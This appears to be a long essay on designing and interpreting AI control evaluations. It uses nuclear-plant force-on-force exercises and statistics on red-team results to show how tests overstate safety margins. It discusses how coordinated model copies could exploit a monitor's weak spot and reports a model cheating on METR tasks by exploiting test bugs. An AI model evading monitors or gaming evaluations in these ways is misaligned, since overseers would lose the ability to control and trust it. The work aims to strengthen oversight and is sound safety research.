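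Until 2025 the NRC also had a *marginal* category, for exercises in which the attackers destroyed part but not all of a target set. Under the new definitions such an exercise would apparently count as effective, although inspectors can still record deficiencies in it. Anyone measuring a margin would want to keep the old category, because a near miss is evidence that capacity was only slightly above demand.

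The NRC publishes the outcomes each year. It reported one ineffective exercise out of 35 for 2023 and none out of 38 for 2024, though four were indeterminate. The figures for 2025 come from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

| Year | Effective | Indeterminate | Marginal | Ineffective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 35 |
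| 2024 | 34 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| 2025 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| All three | 97 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 106 |

The attackers clearly succeeded in 3 of 106 exercises, or 2.8%. If the five indeterminate exercises also counted as attacker successes, the share would be 7.5%. Testers should decide how to count indeterminate runs before the first run, because afterwards they will know which choice makes the protocol look better.

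After an ineffective exercise, the NRC reviews the operator's corrections and stages another attack. But it automatically rates the finding green, meaning "very low" significance, as it did for all eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025. The rating determines how much regulatory follow-up the plant gets. It would be misleading as a measure of the margin, because an attack within the design basis threat had just succeeded.

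### What the auditors found in 2003

GAO's 2003 audit covered all 80 evaluations the NRC carried out from 1991 to 2001, each of which included several mock attacks. Operators had up to 12 months' notice so that they could assemble a second guard force. In at least 45 evaluations, they also used the time to give guards extra training or to add guards, barriers or defensive positions.

| Defences during the evaluation | Evaluations | Attackers won at least once |
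|---|---|---|
| Strengthened beforehand | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |
| All | 80 | 29 (36%) |

This flaw inflates capacity, so the measured margin is too large. If every plant had failed at the rate of those that kept to their security plans, the overall figure would have been 54% instead of 36%. The comparison is confounded, because operators chose whether to prepare and the more diligent ones may have been better at defence anyway. The 54% may also be too low. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used more guards than the plan specified, on average 80% more, although most of the reports didn't mention it. If the official was right, at least seven of the 35 plants in the second row had extra guards too.

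In November 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped operators from adding guards or barriers for an exercise. The Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear sites, lets a site strengthen its defences before a test but requires it to keep the improvements permanently. Either rule would suit an AI developer, since both ensure that the protocol tested is the one used afterwards.

The attackers were also too weak. They were off-duty guards, guards from other plants, and managers, with no training in terrorist tactics, and some had an interest in the defenders winning. The NRC never gave them every capability in the design basis threat. The official in charge said a full test would have been too rigorous, the attackers would have won too often, and the programme might then have been abolished. These flaws reduce demand, so they also make the margin look larger than it is. The official's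 explanation is more worrying, because it means the organisation running the test had a reason to keep the attack weak.

Unrealistic weapons had a less predictable effect. Both sides generally carried rubber guns, so observers had to judge who had hit whom, and in one exercise they couldn't tell when anyone had fired. These mistakes can favour either side, so they mainly make the results noisier, though the observers worked for the operator and may have favoured the guards in doubtful cases. A control evaluation has the same problem when people have to judge whether an attack would have caused harm.

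The NRC objected that GAO had described the programme as it was before September 2001. GAO replied that no permanent replacement existed yet. The NRC introduced one in November 2004, with the three-year cycle, the laser equipment and the trained adversary force.

### The leak of 2006 and the changes since

GAO observed three inspections under the new programme and reported in its 2006 audit that a lapse in protecting information about a planned attack may have helped the guards perform better. The attacks also tended to start soon after the agreed period began, so the guards could guess roughly when to expect them. Both flaws inflate the guards' measured capacity. The NRC revised the procedure behind the lapse and told its inspectors to watch for signs that guards knew about an attack in advance.

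If staff know about a test, the effect on an AI protocol's results could be large, because so much depends on how quickly people respond. Suppose an attack needs another 40 minutes to succeed when monitoring flags it. Staff who know about the test respond in 10 minutes, but on an ordinary night they take 50. The test therefore shows a margin of 30 minutes, when the margin on an ordinary night is −10 minutes. To avoid this error, testers need to specify the defenders' situation as well as the attacker's, with normal staffing and no warning of the test.

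GAO observed that guards at one site changed their behaviour once they had accounted for the number of attackers in the design basis threat. A real attacker doesn't have to keep to that number. The NRC could not validate the site's defence in two of three exercises. The operator spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the site then passed a second inspection. If the defenders of an AI protocol knew that the red team would make, say, three attempts, they could likewise change their behaviour after the third.

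Another limitation is that an exercise ends when the guards stop the attack, so if the outer defences hold, the inner ones go untested. This doesn't bias the overall result. Officials of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, suggested letting the attackers carry on through each layer. This would be easier in a control evaluation, where testers can record that the monitor caught an attack, then let it continue in an isolated copy of the system to see whether the audit would have caught it too. They would then have direct evidence on whether the layers miss the same attacks.

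Attackers clearly won in at most three of 55 inspections from 2023 to 2025, compared with 29 of 80 evaluations in the 1990s and up to 2001. The NRC attributes this to more mature security programmes, and the 2006 audit describes substantial investment by operators. But the attackers, the design basis threat and the number of attacks per inspection have also changed, so the drop doesn't measure how much stronger the defences have become. The NRC says the exercises still expose weaknesses that reviewing the written plans would not readily reveal.

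In April 2026 the commissioners approved an end to NRC-led exercises, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). After the inspection cycle that runs to 2028, operators will conduct the exercises and the NRC will observe. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that this phases out a programme Congress required after the September 11 attacks. The NRC argues that the change reduces unnecessary burden and makes operators better at finding their own deficiencies.

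The transition could remove three safeguards against conflicts of interest: an independent adversary force, standard laser equipment, and NRC-written scenarios. The NRC notes that these safeguards don't apply to the operator-run exercises it already observes, but it is still planning the transition and may extend some of them. If it doesn't, the exercises will probably be biased towards weaker attacks and larger margins, because the results could embarrass the people who choose the scenarios. AI developers that attack their own containment already have this conflict of interest.

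### Likely attackers or affordable ones

The 2006 audit mainly examined how the NRC had chosen its opponent, the design basis threat. The NRC's process mixed the view that this threat should follow intelligence about likely attackers with the view that it should describe what an operator can reasonably be expected to stop.

Its threat analysts began with intelligence, asking what kind of group had used each capability, where, how often, and against how well-defended a target. They sent a draft to the industry and others in January 2003. The same analysts collected the comments while still assessing the threat. NEI objected to the size of the vehicle bomb and to several weapons. It said defending against one of those weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year. The analysts reduced the bomb to the size NEI had proposed and removed a number of the weapons.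 The commissioners then removed two more, although the analysts had strong intelligence for including them.

NRC officials said that the changes came from further analysis, not just the industry's objections, and that they had combined threat analysis with industry consultation to move quickly after September 2001. They later went back to analysing the threat before consulting the industry. GAO found that the analysts had made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. It recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments, so that nobody could suspect the analysts of adjusting the threat to suit the operators.

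GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what is reasonable for private guards, but objected that they had no written criteria for doing so and that individual commissioners had relied on different factors. The NRC replied that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion and that the voting record already explained their reasons.

GAO's argument is stronger, at least for anyone who wants to use the result to estimate a margin. Although a purely intelligence-based threat might require guards to fight an army, which no operator could do, defining the opponent as whatever the operator can afford to stop makes the margin positive by construction. As in the earlier example of a weak red team, the reported failure probability could be far below the real one, and the test results would not reveal the difference.

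A control evaluation should specify both the opponent that the evidence suggests and the one that the protocol has to withstand. It should give a reason for each threat left out and name whoever is responsible for it. For a nuclear plant, the government is responsible for the threats that the plant isn't required to withstand. An AI developer may have nobody to take on that responsibility, but unlike a plant, it can limit the threat it faces by giving the untrusted model less access, running fewer copies of it, or waiting to deploy it. The cost of defending against a threat is therefore a weaker excuse for a developer than for a plant.

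### Writing the specification for an AI model

A specification for a control evaluation can take the same form. The examples below are for an imaginary model that writes code and runs experiments inside the company.

| Item | Nuclear counterpart | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Training, weapons and equipment | Matches the developer's strongest current model on cyberattack tasks, with the same tools |
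| Knowledge of the protocol | What an insider can tell the attackers | Knows how the monitor works, but not which actions the auditors will check |
| Access | The insider's position | Can edit code and start experiments, and begins with no access to the logs |
| Number of tries | Mock attacks per inspection | 20 attempts over three months |
| Coordination between copies | Number of attackers and how they work together | 10 copies that can leave files for one another |
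| Consequences of being caught | Whether attackers will accept death | The first confirmed attack stops every copy |

The *capability* entry needs a reference point that someone can check. "A sophisticated attacker" is too vague, because nobody could judge whether a red team had reached that level, and that judgement has to be made separately. The entry should also name a model version, since the next model may exceed the specified level. The level can depend on what is at stake. DOE sets a tougher threat for sites that store nuclear weapons than for sites where the danger is sabotage, and a developer could likewise set a higher level for a model that can change training code than for one that only summarises documents.

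*Knowledge* covers what the opponent knows at the start and what it can learn along the way. If the protocol tells the model why an action was blocked, the model learns something from each failure. The earlier example of the ten kinds of harmful action showed that a single fact can help the opponent a lot. If the developer can't show that the model lacks a piece of information, the cautious assumption is that the model has it.

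The *access* entry should describe the access the opponent starts with, without ruling out that it could gain more. If the example had said "cannot alter the logs", the specification would have assumed something that the protocol is supposed to ensure. The red team should be free to try to alter them.

The NRC made a related mistake in its treatment of insiders. In 2003 the commissioners added that an operator could make an active insider less likely through background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations. That may well be true, but these measures affect whether an insider will attack, while the rest of the design basis threat describes what an attacker can do. A developer would make the same mistake by specifying a weaker opponent because training has made the model better behaved. Good behaviour is evidence about P(attempt), which a control evaluation deliberately sets to one.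 Using that evidence to weaken the attack as well would count it twice in any estimate of overall risk.

The *number of tries* and the *consequences of being caught* have to be set together. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 95% chance of being caught, and that the remaining 4% fail unnoticed. An opponent that can make 20 attempts whatever happens will succeed at least once with probability

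1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

If the developer stops the model for good the first time it catches an attack, the opponent succeeds only if a success comes before a detection. Let s be the chance of success and c the chance of being caught on each attempt. With no other limit on tries, the chance that the opponent succeeds before the developer has caught it k times is

1 − (c / (s + c))^k

This is about 1.0% if the developer stops the model at the first detection and 3.1% if it waits for the third. The monitor is equally good in all these cases, so the difference between 1% and 18% comes entirely from what the developer does after an alarm. The 1.0% figure holds only if the developer would shut down a valuable model after one confirmed attack. If the developer would probably patch the problem and restart the model, the specification should include that.

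Severe consequences for being caught may also make the opponent more patient, so it attacks less often but at better moments. A red team that faces no consequences has no reason to wait, and may waste attempts that a real opponent would save. The test should therefore impose the specified consequence on the red team too, for example by ending its campaign at the first detection.

For *coordination*, the ability to share information may matter more than the number of copies. The protocol discussed earlier misses nine kinds of action 1% of the time and the tenth kind 40% of the time. Suppose ten copies of the model make one attempt each, their outcomes are independent, and the developer can't stop the others in time after catching one.

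| What the copies can do | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Choose at random, without contact | 39% |
| Agree to try one kind each | 45% |
| All use the weak kind, because one copy has identified it and told the rest | 99% |

Dividing up the work hardly helps them, but passing on one useful fact makes success almost certain. NRC analysts decided against assuming more attackers partly because a larger group would be easier to detect before it attacked. That reasoning doesn't apply to copies of a model that the developer is already running side by side. But the developer knows how many copies there are, whereas the NRC had to estimate the size of terrorist groups from past attacks.

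### What a pass against the specified opponent means

Nuclear plants designed their security around the design basis threat, so GAO concluded that their ability to stop an attack depends essentially on how closely the attack resembles that threat. The NRC's claim in *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* has the same limit, because the agency expects good training and regular exercises to prepare a plant for an attack "equivalent to" the design basis threat. A margin from a control evaluation likewise holds only against the opponent in the specification.

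Even against that opponent, a win gives only a lower bound on the protocol's capacity, just as FAR.AI's price for breaking a model is only a minimum for the models it didn't break. To find the actual capacity, testers have to make the attack stronger until the defence fails. In 2003 GAO reported that DOE often tested its sites beyond their design basis threat. By 2006 the NRC had approved a similar test, but only for operators that volunteered and had clearly won their first two exercises.

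The specification has to match the deployment as well as the model. If a developer tests its protocol against one copy of the model with 20 tries and then runs ten copies that can exchange files, it has measured the margin for a setup it no longer uses.

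## What a count of failed and successful attacks can show

Suppose a red team matching the specification attacks a protocol 200 times and never succeeds. This result limits how high the protocol's failure rate can plausibly be, at least against attacks as strong as this red team's. It doesn't show that the protocol never fails, because a protocol that fails once in 1,000 attempts would still stop all 200 attacks about 82% of the time.

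### The bound from a clean record

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. If p is the same for every attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 200 attempts, the 95% confidence bound is about 1.5%. A protocol with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. The probability that p is below 1.5% also depends on what the assessor believed before the test, so it need not be 95%.

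The bound is approximately 3/n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, credit it to papers by Louis in 1981 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Doctors need the rule for the same reason AI developers do. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder aimed particularly at surgeons, warns against assuming that a technique is safe just because no patient in a series was harmed.

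If one of the 200 attempts succeeds, the estimate rises from zero to 0.5%, but the range of plausible rates changes less. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.1/n to 4.7/n after the first success, which is 0.05% to 2.4% here. The upper end is only about 50% higher than it was with no successes.

### One attempt or fifty

An opponent with k independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is at its upper bound, this equals 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

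| Clean attempts in the test | Bound for 1 attempt | Bound for 10 attempts | Bound for 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% | 95% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 14% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

After 200 clean attempts, an opponent with 50 attempts could therefore still have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer permanently stops the model after its first attempt, the figure stays at 1.5%. Both figures are consistent with the same test result, and which one applies depends on the number of tries and the consequences of being caught in the specification. To lower the bound for 50 attempts to 5%, the red team would need 2,921 clean attempts, or about 58 for each attempt the opponent can make.

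The 53% is a ceiling, and the actual risk may be much lower. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate a single probability instead. They start from a mathematical form of complete ignorance about the failure rate and update it on the test. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of lasting a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

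Applying this to attempts instead of hours gives a 200/250, or 80%, chance that the next 50 attempts all fail, and so a 20% chance of at least one success. The 20% averages over the possible values of p, while the 53% uses the highest value that the test leaves plausible. The 20% is more useful for estimating expected losses, but it depends on the assessor's opinion of p before the test. A developer claiming that the risk is no greater than some amount should use the bound.

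### Related attempts carry less information

When a red team makes 200 attempts, some of them are usually related. For example, the team may write 20 attack plans and try ten variations of each. If the protocol stops the first variation of a plan, it will probably stop the other nine too, so those nine add little information.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint, applies a standard correction from survey statistics, the *design effect*:

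design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts in each group, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, which is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 200 attempts are then equivalent to about 105 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1.5% to roughly 2.8%. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to only 20, and the bound would be 13.9%.

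The 2.8% is an approximation because the design effect corrects the variance of an average. Kaur warns against putting the reduced number into the exact formula as if it were a real count of trials. A beta-binomial model handles the problem more directly by giving each group its own success rate. With the same m and ρ, it gives a bound of about 2.1%, so the simple correction is somewhat too cautious here.

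Testers also can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because if every attempt fails there is no variation to correlate. They need other data, such as the monitor's suspicion scores or earlier tests in which some attacks worked. If they have neither, they can report the bound for several values of ρ.

The unit of counting can be unclear even in a careful disclosure. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters more for deployment because users receive individual responses.

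### An adaptive campaign is one trial

The design effect assumes that the attempts in a group are interchangeable. When attackers adapt, the tenth attempt depends on what they learned from the previous nine and may be much more dangerous than the first, so there is no single p for the formula to bound.

Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. An expert who makes 100 attempts, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting adaptive attempts as separate trials.

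If the 200 failed attempts came from 20 independent campaigns of ten, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9% per campaign. If they came from five campaigns of 40, it is 45%. A single campaign gives a bound of 95%, which is almost no limit. To get the bound below 5%, the testers need 59 campaigns with no successful attack, and it will be hard to find 59 teams that are both skilled and out of contact with one another.

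The mock attacks on US nuclear plants are closer to campaigns than to single attempts, because the attackers plan and rehearse for two weeks. In 2024, 34 exercises had a valid result, and the attackers won none of them. If the exercises were independent, the upper bound on the attackers' success rate would be 8.4% per exercise. The bound should be somewhat higher because exercises in the same inspection share guards and attackers. The bound also describes the average plant, and a particular plant could be much weaker.

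If a strong team studies a protocol in a three-month campaign and finds no way through, that is more reassuring than one failed attempt by a novice. The simple bound cannot reflect this difference because it uses only the number of trials, and each counts as one. To weight the campaign properly, the assessor has to estimate how likely it was to succeed if the protocol had been inadequate.

### How far one result can move an assessor

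Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the risk is elevated and that it is acceptable. For a control evaluation, these might be that the protocol fails in 1% of attempts and that it fails in 0.5%. An assessor begins with some odds between them and multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a clean record of n attempts the ratio is

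Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

where p_u is the failure rate of the unacceptable protocol and p_s that of the acceptable one. With 200 clean attempts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ₀ is 0.365. An assessor who began with even odds would now put the chance that the protocol is the worse one at 27%.

The same 200 attempts provide almost no evidence about rarer failures. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.90, and the assessor's probability falls only from 50% to 47.5%. Kaur defines an evaluation's *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. Evidence of safety and evidence of danger have separate ceilings, and a record with no successful attacks reaches the one for safety. Rescoring or regrouping the same raw results cannot raise either ceiling.

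Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean attempts needed to shift the odds by a chosen amount. The table shows Kaur's figures for distinguishing a given failure rate from a rate half as large. The second row uses a different standard, which requires enough attempts that a protocol with the stated failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing a clean record.

| What the clean record should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
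|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Wrongly pass the protocol less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The factor an assessor should demand depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If wrongly approving a protocol is 100 times as bad as delaying it unnecessarily, and the initial odds are even, the required factor is 100. The test then needs 915 clean attempts for a failure rate of one in 100, and about 92,000 for one in 10,000.

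Even 100,000 independent attempts are too few to detect a twofold shift in failure rates below about one in 72,000. That many attempts is realistic for short prompts but very optimistic for a control evaluation, in which one attempt can take hours of computing and some human review. With 500 attempts, the limit is about one in 360.

Kaur argues that calling safety benchmarks nearly worthless goes too far. Of eight public test suites, all with 2,100 or fewer items, most were large enough to provide useful evidence about harms that occur once in 100 responses, but all were far too small for the rarest harms. In some cases, a clean record is even stronger evidence than a successful attack. A bad protocol with a suspected failure rate of 1% would fail about five times on average in 520 attempts, so even a record with one failure is evidence that the tested protocol is the better one.

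That last result should be interpreted carefully when the opponent is intelligent. Using the formula means treating the one success as bad luck that will recur at the same low rate, but the opponent may have found a method that works nearly every time. Testers should repeat that attack to see how often it works before they treat a single success as reassuring.

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, a security firm's research lab, calls the mathematics "elementary". The central bound dates from 1983, and anyone can check the formulas by hand. The failure rates are less certain, since the paper mostly assumes them because developers publish few usable figures. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both harmful results and trials.

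### When a failed attack is evidence

For adaptive campaigns, Kaur replaces the failure rates with two probabilities. In a control evaluation, q₁ is the chance that the campaign succeeds against a bad protocol, and q₀ is the chance that it succeeds against a good one. The evidence from one failed campaign, measured in bits, is its *discrimination*:

κ = |log₂((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))|

Each bit of evidence halves the odds that the protocol is bad, and n independent failed campaigns provide nκ bits. The examples below start from even odds. The first three use Kaur's illustrative values, which do not come from real red teams, and the last adds a weak one.

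| Chance of beating a bad protocol (q₁) | Chance of beating a good one (q₀) | Bits from one failed campaign | Chance the protocol is bad, after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.015 | 49.7% |

In the third row, the campaign is strong, but its failure gives no evidence about whether the protocol is good or bad, because the campaign had a 10% chance of failing either way. An attack success rate reported alone has the same problem because it doesn't show how well the same attack would have done against a different defence.

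The last row is probably the greater worry in AI control. A weak red team fails nearly every time, whatever it attacks. It would take more than 200 independent failures by the team in that row to provide as much evidence as one failure by the team in the first row. The first row also shows why it is reasonable to count a long campaign as one trial. A failed campaign by experts can provide more evidence than thousands of routine attempts if it would probably have succeeded against a bad protocol.

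Testers can estimate q₁ by running the campaign against a protocol with a known weakness (called a *positive control*). If the red team includes a model that tries harder in that exercise than in the real test, the estimate will be too high. Kaur considers q₀ harder to estimate, because estimating it requires a protocol already known to be good. An upper limit on q₀ is enough for a cautious calculation, since a higher q₀ makes κ smaller.

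### What software engineers found about very rare failures

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit when they studied software in aircraft and other critical systems. A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. By their formula, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of running another t₀ hours without failing. Engineers with no prior knowledge of a system's reliability would therefore have to observe a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years for a single copy, to be even 50% confident that it would last another billion.

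Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't solve the problem. In one command-and-control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. Testers find and remove frequent faults first, so each later improvement takes longer and adds less to reliability.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw only one way to rule this out, which was to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. The same reasoning applies when a developer patches a protocol during a red-team exercise. Suppose the red team succeeds on its 60th attempt, the developer fixes the weakness, and the next 140 attempts fail. Only those 140 tested the final protocol, so the upper bound is 2.1%, not the 1.5% that 200 failed attempts would give.

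Other evidence, such as a development method's track record, adds only limited confidence. If a method has produced n successful products in n tries, and the engineers began with no opinion about it, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, far short of what a critical system needs. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good track record with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either does alone, but not dramatically more.

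*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) revisited the argument, partly to correct readers who thought it had set a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford. By 2011, computers had made simulated testing much cheaper, and it mattered more whether the test equipment and the procedure for identifying failures could be trusted. In a control evaluation, if the graders miss half of all successful attacks, 200 attempts with no detected success support an upper bound of 3.0% on the success rate, not 1.5%. If the graders can't recognise some kind of harm at all, the results give no bound on how often attacks cause it.

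AI control faces at least the difficulty found for software. Littlewood and Strigini assume that the test cases are statistically representative of real use. Engineers can sometimes arrange this for an aircraft, but a hostile model would choose its actions because they differ from the ones the developer tested.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Since 2025, researchers have developed ways to estimate how likely a rare model behaviour is without waiting for it to occur. These methods use the probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible outputs, so a run without a failure can still show how close the model came to one.

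In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each of several hundred test queries is to produce a harmful output. They rescale the ten highest probabilities so that the upper tail should follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. From 900 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse tests.

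The method underestimated worst-query risk in about a third of its forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. It assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues state both assumptions, but control evaluations are designed to let attackers adapt.

A different approach is *importance sampling*. Researchers alter the model to make the failure common, count failures in the altered version, and correct for the alteration. If a particular harmful output is 1,000 times as likely in the altered model, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

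They also showed that a single sample per query can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Benign rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

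Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, create the altered model by reversing the effect of safety training. In their main example, a model completes security-related code and occasionally chooses an unsafe method. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures before or after the safety training, so direct counting couldn't show whether the training had helped. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the reference values from direct measurement.

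Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated failure probabilities as low as one in a billion, though on models far smaller than current leading systems, partly because checking the accuracy of such estimates takes so much computing. They point out that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure happens. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), methods that search for triggering inputs often find none for the rarest events, so their estimate is zero. A developer whose red team finds no successful attack can likewise wrongly conclude that the probability of one is zero.

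If the monitor is a language model, its developer could use these methods to estimate how often it would approve a particular harmful action by chance, even if that happens only once in 100,000 checks. That estimate would matter against an opponent that can repeat the action. But the methods of Angell, Reichherzer and Yang measure random variation in a model's response to a given input, and an opponent looks for an input that the monitor is more likely to approve. The methods also can't estimate the probability that a tired engineer will dismiss an alert. Testers still depend on counting failed and successful campaigns to evaluate the protocol as a whole.

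### Reporting the best of many attacks

Combining the results of several attack strategies can hide the most dangerous one, as with the ten kinds of harmful action. Suppose a red team makes ten attempts with each of 20 strategies and all 200 fail. The bound of 1.5% applies to an opponent that picks a strategy at random. The red team tried the best strategy only ten times, so the bound for an opponent that always uses it is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

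If some attempts succeed, the testers may report only the strategy with the highest success rate. That measured rate is usually higher than the strategy's true rate, even though reporting it seems cautious. If 20 strategies each have a true success rate of 5% and the red team tries each one 20 times, the highest measured rate will average about 16% by luck alone. *Valuing Winners* (2026) discusses this gap, known as the *winner's curse*, between the estimate for a selected option and its true average.

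*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average size of the error when the candidates are compared on fresh data:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × z_K

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and z_K is the expected highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution. The example has no real differences, so h² is zero. With σ of about 4.9 percentage points and z₂₀ of about 1.87, the formula gives an overstatement of 9 points and a measured rate of 14%. The exact average is slightly higher because counts of rare successes aren't normally distributed.

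Overstating the attack makes the margin look too small, which is an error on the safe side. Selecting among protocols can make it look too large. Suppose a developer tests ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 3%, and makes 100 attempts against each. The chance that at least one version shows no failures is about 39%. The developer could then report only that version and claim, with supposed 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 3%.

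Keeping only the changes that seem to help causes a similar error. In an example from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a change makes a system one unit worse, and the random measurement error has a standard deviation of one unit. The test usually shows a loss, which is correct. When it shows a gain and the developer accepts the change, the measurement is too favourable by an average of 1.53 units. A protocol built through many such decisions could look steadily better in testing while improving much less in reality.

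Testers can fix this by separating the search from the measurement. They can use the first runs to find the strongest attack and settle on the final protocol, then run that attack against that protocol again, with the number of attempts fixed in advance. If 200 fresh and independent attempts all fail, the 1.5% bound is valid for that attack. It doesn't cover an opponent that can devise new attacks, so a claim about such an opponent needs fresh campaigns by teams that have not seen the earlier results.

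## Judging how strong the red team was

If a red team never gets past a protocol, either the protocol is strong or the red team was weak, and an assessor can't tell which from the number of failed attacks. The margin measured in the test applies to the untrusted model only if the red team was at least as strong as that model. The assessor needs separate evidence that it was, covering six premises.

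| Premise | Error if it is false | Sign that it is false | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red team is at least as capable as the untrusted model | Demand too low | It scores lower on the same attack tasks | Use a stronger model, or give the red team advantages that offset the gap |
| It makes a full effort | Demand too low | It misses weaknesses that it should be able to find | Train it on the task, and plant weaknesses to check |
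| It knows as much about the protocol | Demand too low | It does much better after a briefing | Hand over everything the untrusted model could learn |
| It has enough time to search | Demand too low | It is still finding new attacks when the test ends | Continue until the successes level off |
| It tries every kind of action that is possible in deployment | Demand too low | Deployment records contain actions that no attack used | List the possible actions and attack through each |
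| Monitors and staff behave as they do in normal use | Capacity too high | Settings or staffing differ between the test and an ordinary day | Test without warning, on the normal settings |

All six failures make the margin look larger than it is. Doing well in one respect doesn't make up for failing in another, because a skilled red team that makes no effort is no better than an incompetent one. By contrast, a red team that is stronger than the untrusted model makes the margin look too small. This is the safer mistake, though it may lead the developer to give up useful work.

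### Measuring the opponent's capability

Testers need a common scale to compare the red team with the untrusted model. One candidate is the *time horizon* used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts:

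| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. If a protocol can withstand opponents with a time horizon of up to 100 hours, its safety factor against GPT-5.6 Sol would be 8.8 on the first estimate, 1.4 on the second, and below 0.4 on the third. Only the third estimate implies that the protocol would fail.

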